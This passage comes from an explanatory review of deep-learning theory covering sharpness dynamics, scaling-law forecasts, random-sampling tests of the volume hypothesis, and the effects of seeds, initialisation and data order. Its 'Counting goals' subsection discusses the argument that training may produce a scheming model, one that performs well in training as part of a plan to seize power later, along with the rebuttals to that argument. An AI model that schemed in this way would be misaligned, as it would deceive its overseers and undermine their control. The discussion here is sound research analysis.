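A small example with two weights, x and s, and loss ½sx² − ½s shows why the sharpness drops. The curvature in the x direction is s, and the slope with respect to s is ½x² − ½. While x is close to zero, each step with η = 0.1 raises s by about 0.05. Once s passes 20, x grows with each step while alternating in sign. When x² exceeds 1, each step lowers s, and once s is below 20, x shrinks again. The swings in x largely cancel, but their effect on s accumulates because it depends on x².

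Damian, Nichani and Lee showed in 2023 that the same thing happens in general. Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance x from a point w along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term produces the swings. The last term, which is missing from the usual second-order analysis, also pushes every step toward lower sharpness, and this push grows with x². Gradient descent therefore stabilises itself, even though its update rule has no explicit curvature term.

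The individual swings can be chaotic, especially when several directions reach the limit together. Cohen and colleagues instead derived an equation for the average path, which they call a central flow. With one direction at the limit, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². Its value follows from the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η: the swings must be just large enough to cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise. In the two-weight example, this requires σ² = 1.

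The resulting path lowers the loss but never enters regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The learning rate therefore sets both the speed of training and the sharpness limit. Doubling it halves the limit, so training can no longer reach some solutions.

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six architectures, using small photographs for the image models and a synthetic sorting task for the sequence models. They ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights. Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow, much closer than to the ordinary smooth path without the sharpness term. The flow also predicted the averaged loss curve and the size of gradient descent's swings, and the network's outputs under the flow generally matched those of the real run. A similar flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, was somewhat less accurate.

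The flow's errors grew with the learning rate. It was also less accurate with ReLU units, whose response has a kink, and tended to be less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, than with squared error. The flow has no rigorous derivation and covers only training on the full dataset without momentum. Cohen (2026) points out in the lecture slides *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* that with SGD, the sharpness stops rising before it reaches 2/η.

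Central flows are good evidence that a network's long-run path can be predicted without modelling every oscillation. Following a flow doesn't save computation, though, because it requires repeatedly calculating the curvature along the path, which was feasible only for small networks. The theory also treats the loss as a black box, so it doesn't explain how avoiding sharp regions changes what the network learns.

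### Forecasts from smaller runs

Developers of large language models need to know roughly how good a model will be before they pay to train it. They use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of smaller runs. Within a family of architectures, the final test loss follows a power law in computing power, amount of data and network size. If the exponent for computing power were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. On logarithmic axes the power law is a straight line, which developers can extend to a larger run. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included such a forecast for the model's final loss.

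Nobody derived these curves from the update rule. Simon and colleagues describe several proposed explanations, most of them based on structure in the data, but the architecture and optimiser may matter too. No theory can yet reliably calculate the exponent in realistic settings before anyone has trained a model. Forecasts from these curves work, when they do, because the larger run continues a pattern in the smaller ones.

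Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict than the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend.

The text used to measure the loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on the C4 text collection, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured the loss on computer code.

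Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the models. On one set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend in one study, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but they did show a trend in another study with a wider range. The 39% figure therefore describes one set of experiments, and better methods may raise it.

Loss seems to predict capability much better when the training data is held fixed. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls one such finding the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is a measure of language-model loss). It attributes the main result to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to capability across different sizes, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens, provided that the models train on the same data. This is compatible with the earlier experiment on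 strings of a's and b's, because its prompts never occur in the training data and a benchmark score is a poor guide to behaviour on such inputs.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the formula used to forecast task performance, and reports accurate predictions for long-context versions of two Llama-2 models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's mean absolute error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted logistic curves, and it worked on model families that weren't in its training data. But it can't forecast accuracy from the training recipe alone, because it needs scores from earlier in the run.

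### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that the solvable networks, the infinite-width limits and the measured regularities are parts of an emerging theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to the physics of gases, which relates pressure to volume and temperature without following each particle. Learning mechanics would predict coarse statistics of typical runs, such as the loss and the sharpness, but not the individual weights.

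Much of this work depends on the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation of an infinitely large one. Its proponents acknowledge that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. The hypothesis would be false if limited size provided some general benefit that nothing else could.

Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that decades of work have failed to produce a theory of deep learning by arguing that large networks are recent and unusually easy to experiment on, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They accept that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with language models, and expect the gap to take a long time to close. But they say partial theories are already useful, for example in transferring learning rates from small models to large ones. They tell those who would rather have a theory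 of data that the field needs both. They also doubt that AI will make human theorists unnecessary, partly because people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

The objection most relevant to predicting goals is that a theory of weights and gradients works at too low a level to capture a model's high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues answer by dividing the study of deep learning into levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for understandable mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. They place capabilities, personality and goals in psychology, the level farthest from learning mechanics. This division is reasonable, but most of the objection remains, because nobody has yet connected the levels well enough to predict a language model's goals from an update rule.

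Simon and colleagues say that no one has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and that it is unclear why Adam and Muon train large language models better than SGD. Researchers widely believe that training favours simple functions, but they have made this precise only in very specific settings. Until they find a measure of simplicity that applies more broadly, they can't use this belief to predict which of two zero-loss solutions a run will reach.

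## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

If a network generalises well because gradient descent tends to reach certain zero-loss solutions, then a training method without that tendency should do worse. The crudest such method is to draw all the weights at random, check whether the network labels every training example correctly, and draw again if it doesn't. Chiang, Ni and colleagues call this guess and check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). Repeating it produces a set of networks that fit the data without any updates. The experimenter then trains the same architecture on the same data with SGD and compares the two groups on held-out inputs. The guessed networks' accuracy must come from the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights, and the remaining gap between the groups is the effect of the update rule.

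The conjecture that the gap is small is called the volume hypothesis. The volume of a region of weight space is the share of random draws that land in it. According to the hypothesis, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the weights that generalise well need not form one large region and could instead occupy many small regions with similar test performance.

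### Random weights favour simple functions

A single unit shows why random sampling can work. Take a unit with two inputs, each +1 or −1, that outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. There are 16 ways to label the four possible input pairs. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, each of the six simplest labellings (always yes, always no, and copying or inverting one input) has probability 1/12. Each of the eight labellings that treat one pair differently from the other three has probability 1/16. The last two, which depend on whether the inputs match, never occur.

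Now let the training data be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both labelled "yes". Four labellings fit:

| Labelling | Share if all four count equally | Share of the weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 25% | 40% |
| No only on (1, −1) | 25% | 30% |
| No only on (−1, 1) | 25% | 30% |
| Yes only when the inputs match | 25% | 0% |

In large networks the imbalance is far greater. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises work which found that a function's probability under random weights falls roughly exponentially with its complexity (the length of its shortest description). This bias towards simple functions depends on the architecture and the weight distribution. Networks moved into a "chaotic" regime have a weaker bias and generalise worse.

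### What a guess costs

The expected number of guesses is one divided by the probability that a random network fits. If a network's answers were coin flips, fitting 16 images from two classes would take about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion. For 10,000 images, the number would have more than 3,000 digits. With ten classes, fitting just 30 images would take 10³⁰ guesses. A bias towards simple functions makes a fit more likely on learnable data, but the number of guesses still rises exponentially with the number of examples. Researchers have therefore either kept to a few dozen images or replaced guessing with a calculation.

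In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) approximated random sampling of wide but finite networks using a formula for infinitely wide ones. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance (a Gaussian process), and the formula gives their distribution conditioned on the training data.

In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images from MNIST, a standard dataset. They treated each possible labelling of the test images as a separate function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions compatible with perfect training accuracy. They trained the network with SGD a million times from different random starts, drew a million samples from the Gaussian process, and counted how often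 each function appeared.

The two methods mostly found the same functions with similar frequency. The 913 functions found by both accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and each one's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was slightly higher for SGD (1.88%) than for random sampling (1.61%).

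Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement with other optimisers, including Adam, and on clothing images, film reviews and radar data, though some of those comparisons needed a further approximation. The functions found by the neural tangent kernel approximation to gradient descent covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The approximation that doesn't use gradient descent came closer to SGD's behaviour, which is some evidence against the view that the update rule mostly determines which functions SGD finds.

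### Literal guessing on a few images

Chiang and colleagues guessed the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, by drawing each one uniformly between −1 and 1. Their version had more than 10,000 weights. The training sets held between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet can fit such a set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet the guessed networks reached test accuracy that Chiang and colleagues describe as comparable to SGD's.

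For that comparison, Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by training loss, after normalising the weights, and compared only networks in the same group. In slides for a talk, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better than guessing without the grouping, because most guessed networks have higher losses. SGD may help partly by lowering the loss further after every training example is classified correctly, and the grouping removes that effect from the comparison.

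Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. They repeated the test with 2,000 LeNets per method, each fitted to the same 16 images of zeros and sevens:

| Method and starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard smaller weights | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network. They produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny as soon as the network labels the training images correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and SGD stalls with the decision boundary close to those images. The scale doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change the class it predicts.

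Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training data perfectly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. So in this setting the networks that generalise best occupy a small part of the volume that fits the data, and SGD still moves towards them. This is direct evidence against the volume hypothesis, at least when training on 16 images.

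### More data narrows the gap

Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images and Peleg and Hein used at most 32, which might explain why they disagree. Pakman and colleagues tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and of a similar set of clothing images. Guessing weights at random is infeasible with that many images, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics and restricted every weight to +1 or −1.

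The algorithm moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and is more likely to accept a move to a combination with a lower estimated count. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates should be close to the true counts. The researchers could then find the most common test accuracy among networks with perfect training accuracy, which is the test accuracy that random sampling from those networks would almost certainly give.

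Across three architectures with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, SGD's advantage over that value generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues also describe experiments by Yang and colleagues with larger training sets, in which the most common networks often generalised at least as well as carefully tuned SGD, although in one case the effect disappeared in wide networks. The amount of training data therefore seems to be a good part of the explanation. The evidence is still limited to small networks, and language models are not normally trained with binary weights.

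### Width and depth

The shape of the network matters too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied this mathematically in matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements.

They proved that guess and check gets worse as the width grows, approaching the performance of a single random draw of weights that ignores the data. In a very wide factorisation with random weights, the entries of the product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about unmeasured directions. For Gaussian weights, the advantage over a single random draw shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear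 case, so gradient descent is provably better than guessing on some problems.

Increasing depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, most weight settings that fit the measurements also recover it. The probability of failing to recover it falls at least as fast as 1/d for depth d. The architecture alone provides the right bias in this case because the target happens to have rank one.

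Peleg and Hein's image experiments came out differently:

| Change | Small image networks (Peleg and Hein) | Matrix factorisation (Alexander and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Wider | SGD improves, guessing stays about the same | Gradient descent stays good, guessing falls to chance |
| Deeper | Guessing gets worse, SGD gets worse or stays the same | Guessing approaches gradient descent |

Both found that gradient descent matters more in wide networks. They disagree about depth, and neither result settles what happens in ordinary deep networks. Peleg and Hein used very little data and expect depth to help random sampling when there is more data. The depth theorem requires a linear network and a rank-one target. The width theorem excludes ReLU and fixes in advance how closely the model must fit the measurements.

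*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a more favourable result for guessing in ReLU networks of any depth. Suppose a small network with w units per layer and d layers answers correctly. A larger network, with W units per layer and D layers, can contain a copy of it. The weights leading into the copy must be about right, which constrains roughly wW weights per layer. The other weights, nearly W² per layer, can take any value because the copy's output does not depend on the units they feed.

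If each constrained weight is close enough with probability 1/q, a random network contains a copy of the small network with probability about q^(−wWD). A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits all n training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Most networks that fit the examples therefore have error below ε once εn is well above wWD ln q. The required precision rises with the small network's depth d, which makes the final error bound proportional to wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

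For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the data requirement is proportional to a quantity that equals 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound still grows with W, so for a fixed amount of data it becomes useless once the network is wide enough. This is compatible with Alexander and colleagues' theorem. Madhow and Wang also proved a version for data with some wrong labels. The random network has to fit the wrong labels too, but it can still give the right answer on most new inputs.

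### Counting goals

Similar reasoning appears in arguments about what goals advanced AI systems will have. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out an influential version in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument is roughly that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training now would serve nearly all of them. High-reward schemers therefore outnumber high-reward non-schemers and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless there is some further reason why training would avoid it.

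Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks always overfit, yet trained networks generalise. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises must give specific answers on new inputs, while one that overfits can give almost any answer. Belrose and Pope concluded that a count is not evidence without a justified measure, meaning a reason to give the counted possibilities equal weight.

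In the MNIST experiment, giving equal weight to every labelling that fits the training data would predict an error rate of about 50%, but SGD's error rate was 1.88%. Of the 10³⁰ such labellings, more than half get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong.

Evan Hubinger replied in discussion of the post that the count should instead be over parameter settings or programs, many more of which implement simple functions than complicated ones. Counting this way removes the prediction of overfitting, but it doesn't automatically defeat the argument about schemers. That argument becomes a claim that schemers occupy more of the volume of well-performing weights, which could be true or false. Carlsmith's looser form of the argument survives similarly, because the success of generalisation is a good reason to dismiss the worry about overfitting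 but not obviously a reason to dismiss scheming.

The sampling results favour this reply over the unweighted count. Volume predicted what SGD would find well on 10,000 images but poorly on 16, so even a correct count by volume would need adjusting for the update rule. Volume also depends on the distribution chosen for the weights. In the single-unit example, drawing b between −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1 raises the share of "always yes" from 40% to 86%. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that reasonable choices of distribution make little difference for ReLU networks, but a counting argument about another kind of system would need similar evidence for that system.

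None of these experiments measured the volume of anything like a goal. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same function if they agreed on 100 test images drawn from the same source as the training data. A schemer and an honest model could agree on every such input, so this method would count them as the same function. In discussing the volume hypothesis, Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a network generalises well depends on the target used to judge it, which the training set alone doesn't determine. Random sampling can favour simple functions without favouring the intended one, if an unintended goal is just as simple.

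Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a goal is a separate component that could be swapped while the rest of the model stays the same. If they are right, counting networks couldn't estimate "the number of possible goals". Defining goals by behaviour avoids that idea, but it would still require knowing how much volume of weight space leads to each pattern of behaviour in unfamiliar situations. For a language model, the relevant samples wouldn't start from random weights, because developers train its later behaviour into a network that has already learned from a large body of text.

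## Repeated runs with different seeds, starting weights and data order

Researchers can also keep the update rule, which random sampling removes, and repeat the whole training process several times with one factor changed. They then compare the finished models. If the models match, someone could have predicted the outcome without knowing that factor. This section covers changes to the seed, the size of the starting weights and the order of the data.

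### Fifty pretraining runs

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most evidence about seeds comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run took 143,000 steps through the Pile, a public collection of English text. The seed set both the starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches, so these runs can't separate their effects.

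For a given model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a test with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer on about five questions in eight. Some of this disagreement is probably random, since small models can't answer many of the questions reliably.

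Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. A forecast of accuracy based on the other seeds would therefore usually have been right.

### How runs drift apart and together

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to study when the differences arise. They compared the probabilities that two models, p and q, give to each possible next token s (a word or part of a word), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

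KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

This is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It went through four phases:

| Training steps | Models from different seeds | What they are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Stay about equally similar | Almost nothing: all tokens are still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Quickly become more similar | How common each token is overall |
| 256 to 2,000 | Quickly become less similar | How to use the preceding text |
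| After 2,000 | Slowly become more similar again, if they are large enough | How to continue patterns from earlier in the text |

The loss fell throughout, even while the models were becoming less similar. This is possible because two models can both get closer to the true distribution of text by correcting different errors.

Larger models became similar again faster. The smallest models were about as different from one another at the end of training as at the start. The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the". On rare words, they ended up less similar than before training, when they all gave every token nearly the same probability.

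If every run fitted the distribution of text perfectly, all the models would give the same probabilities, so it makes sense that better models agree more. But this argument applies only to text that could occur in the training data, not to the "abaa" prompts in the earlier experiment. Fehlauer and colleagues used a small sample of 4,662 tokens, and they caution that the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

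### Similar test scores, different rules

An older experiment shows how much seeds can matter on data that differs from the training distribution. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early Transformer language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the examples.

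The 100 models had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test set. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if they contain the same words. The shortcut usually gives the right answer on the ordinary test set, but "the judge thanked the actor" doesn't imply "the actor thanked the judge". Some models were almost always wrong on certain types of these pairs, while others did far better.

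Juneja and colleagues later asked whether such models form distinct groups. They took the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two fine-tuned models and measured the loss along the straight line between them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α going from 0 to 1

If the loss stays low along the straight line between two models' weights, the models are linearly connected. This is the simplest form of mode connectivity, the existence of low-loss paths between trained networks. If the loss rises in the middle, there is a barrier between the models. Juneja and colleagues found clusters of models that were connected to each other but separated by barriers from models outside the cluster. The clusters also generalised differently, with models in one relying mostly on which words appeared and models in another using sentence structure.

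Two models can behave identically even if there is a loss barrier between them. Suppose a network multiplies its input by ab, where a and b are its weights, and the correct multiplier is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical outputs, but the weights halfway between them, (0, 0), give zero for every input. Models with no barrier between them can also behave differently, as can the zero-loss solutions of the earlier two-weight linear model, which all lie on one line. Juneja and colleagues' result is informative because they also tested how the clusters behaved.

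### The scale of the starting weights in practice

In the diagonal linear network, the scale of the starting weights determined which zero-loss solution gradient descent reached. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of effect in ResNets, a standard family of image networks, trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random starting weights by a common factor, varied from 0.1 to 2.5 in 25 steps, with ten seeds for each setting.

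With plain SGD, a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, so it gave no hint of the difference. Other recipes depended much less on the starting scale:

| Recipe, with batches of 128 | Gap in test accuracy between best and worst scale |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 points |
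| The same for 5,000 passes | About 26 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| Adam, AdamW or Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 to 4.7 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 points |
| Tuned SGD | 0.0 points |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and AdamW is a version of Adam that includes it. The tuned recipe combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. It also had the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

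SGD is probably sensitive partly because these networks normalise their layers' outputs. Multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 10 leaves its output unchanged but makes its gradient a tenth as large. An SGD step then changes the weights by only a hundredth as much relative to their size. Adam's step doesn't shrink with the gradient, so the relative change in the weights falls only to a tenth.

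### How long training takes to forget its start

Das and colleagues explain the pattern with the same two-weight network, which multiplies its input by ab. Let r be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. The slope for a is then rb and the slope for b is ra, so one step of gradient descent gives

a ← a − ηrb

b ← b − ηra

Squaring and subtracting shows what happens to the imbalance between the weights:

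a² − b² ← (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

With infinitely small steps, the imbalance keeps its starting value throughout training. Steps of ordinary size gradually reduce it, at a rate proportional to η². Random variation between batches adds to r², and adds more when batches are small.

Weight decay of strength λ multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ, which multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ηλ. Adam tends to move both weights by similar amounts even if their slopes differ, so it can change the imbalance by an amount proportional to η rather than η².

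This suggests three ways to measure how far forgetting has progressed, each a sum over all the training steps:

| What erases the memory of the start | Amount added at each step |
|---|---|
| Noise from SGD's batches | η² / batch size |
| Weight decay | ηλ |
| Adam's rescaling | η |

For SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the first sum reaches only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, ignoring learning-rate decay. These small values explain why training longer hardly helped. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, the sum reaches about 4.7, and the accuracy gap fell from 22.8 to 9.7 points. Weight decay had a similar threshold. At batch size 128 and learning rate 0.01, the gap was 17.4 points when the sum was 0.94 and less than one point when it was 4.7.

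These sums are only rough guides, because the same value of 4.7 went with very different gaps in the two cases. Das and colleagues proved the relationships only for linear networks and tested only ResNets on CIFAR-10. They also measured how test accuracy depends on the scale of the starting weights. The language-model runs had similar accuracy but often gave different answers, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the finished networks are the same.

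The results also limit what theories about random networks can explain. Das and colleagues argue that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, such as weight decay and SGD's noise, rather than from the random starting weights. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD generalised worse from large starting weights. It doesn't contradict the close match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling, because they didn't vary the scale of the starting weights in that comparison.

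### Why the order of two steps matters

Suppose a model takes one step on dataset A and one on dataset B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights θ. Let H_A and H_B be the Hessians of those losses, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move.

After a step on A, the weights are θ − ηg_A. The gradient of B's loss there is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Subtracting η times this gradient gives the endpoint for A then B:

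θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Swapping A and B gives the other endpoint:

θ_BA ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The terms proportional to η are the same, so they cancel:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0, with L_A = ½(θ − 1)², L_B = (θ + 1)² and η = 0.1. The starting gradients of A and B are −1 and 2, and their second derivatives are 1 and 2. Training on A first moves the weight to 0.1, where B's gradient is 2.2, so the second step moves it to −0.12. Training on B first moves it to −0.2, where A's gradient is −1.2, so the second step moves it to −0.08. The A-first result minus the B-first result is −0.04, and the formula gives the same value, 0.01 × (2 × (−1) − 1 × 2) = −0.04. The formula is exact here because both losses are quadratic.

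For some target data E, the dot product of this gap with the gradient of E's loss predicts which order is better. If the result is negative, A then B should give the lower loss. In the example, if the target is A itself, the result is (−1) × (−0.04) = 0.04, which is positive, so B then A should give the lower loss. The actual losses on A are 0.627 for A then B and 0.583 for B then A.

### Predicting the better order in language models

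The expression H_B g_A − H_A g_B is a Lie bracket, which measures how much the order of two motions matters. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) used it to study training order in a toy example and in pretraining on two languages. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) derived a forecast from it and tested that forecast on several language models.

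In each trial, Sweeney chose two training sources and a target, such as computer code, legal text and Wikipedia. He computed the forecast from the starting weights, then trained the model in both orders on the same batches and checked which had the lower loss on the target. The results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, came from 1,020 trials at each length:

| SGD steps on each source | Correct forecasts |
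|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 65.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time. For another model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, accuracy was 98.1% after one step on each source and 73.1% after 20. The forecast also takes less compute than trying both orders if training takes more than about three or four steps per source. It is derived from the update rule, but it predicts only which order gives a lower loss.

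In most of the language-model tests, Sweeney trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, which hold about 1–2% of the weights. When he trained similar matrices in the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the forecast was right 80.9% of the time. With AdamW, the kind of optimiser that developers more often use, the forecast was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps per source.

### Momentum changes the formula

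AdamW is harder to predict partly because it keeps a running average of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that momentum alone makes the order effect proportional to η instead of η². Suppose momentum's running average starts at zero, and each step keeps 90% of it and adds 10% of the new gradient. After two steps, the first gradient has contributed 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its full size, and the second 0.1. Swapping the two datasets therefore shifts the endpoint by about 0.09η(g_B − g_A). In the one-weight example, this shift is +0.027, compared with −0.04 under plain gradient descent, so the choice of optimiser can reverse the direction of the order effect. With momentum alone, the effect proportional to η comes mainly from the order of the last few batches, because later steps apply the rest of the earlier gradients.

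Sweeney also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with AdamW on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders for each. The mixtures differed by less than 0.002 in average loss on held-out text. Depending on the learning rate, 16.5% to 43.7% of comparisons between one run of each mixture reversed the sign of this difference. An engineer choosing between two nearly equal recipes could therefore easily pick the wrong one after a single run of each, though the difference in loss would be very small.

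### Does the order leave a lasting trace?

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested whether the weights can be used to identify which of two datasets a model was trained on first. He took two models, one trained in each order, and compared the difference between their weights with the predicted bracket. After one SGD step per dataset, this identified the order correctly in 66 of 72 cases. A similar test using only one of the two models did no better than chance on three of the four language models.

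The trace faded quickly when Sweeney trained both versions of a four-billion-weight model further on identical batches from a third source. In the runs where the trace was present at first, the median share that remained was 27% after four more steps, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. Other traces may last longer. Sweeney cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who could tell from a model's internal activity which of its fine-tuning datasets had come earlier.

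### Order effects in longer fine-tuning

In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did 761 fine-tuning runs to teach pairs of competition mathematics skills to 12 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The largest order effect they found was a difference of 0.062 in score, where 1 would be perfect. When they repeated that comparison twice, the differences were +0.010 and −0.015. The original difference seems to have been noise, since some order will always score best in a search over many.

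When Chen and colleagues scored models on both skills, those trained on a mix of the two scored 0.048 higher than those taught one after the other. About three quarters of this difference came from models forgetting the skill they had learned first.

The order of the training data had a much larger effect when the data conflicted. Chen and colleagues split a set of problems into random halves and wrote the answers to each half in a different format, both correct but incompatible. Training on the halves in sequence rather than mixed together made little difference to how many problems a model could solve. But it changed how often the model used one of the formats, by 0.27 in one test and 0.44 in another, compared with 0.005 when both halves used the same format. Labelling each training problem with its format removed the effect.

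Similarly, in the one-weight example, the loss is lowest at a weight of 1 on dataset A and −1 on dataset B, so training to convergence on each in turn always ends at the best weight for the second dataset. If both datasets had the same best weight, training would end there in either order.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Sweeney's forecasts may also have seemed worse over longer runs because they were scored against unreliable measurements. When they repeated their own comparisons, only four of six skill pairs kept the same better order. If each comparison finds the truly better order with probability q, two comparisons agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 4/6 when q is about 0.79, so even a perfect forecast would match the measured result only about 79% of the time. Six pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation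 is right. The forecasting formula should get worse over longer runs anyway, because it assumes that the weights stay close to their starting point.

### Order in pretraining

The order of pretraining data matters more in small models. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the same text in different ways, such as by word frequency or by the variety of its verbs. To compare the runs, they tracked 14 statistics of the weights and used a statistical model to divide training into phases.

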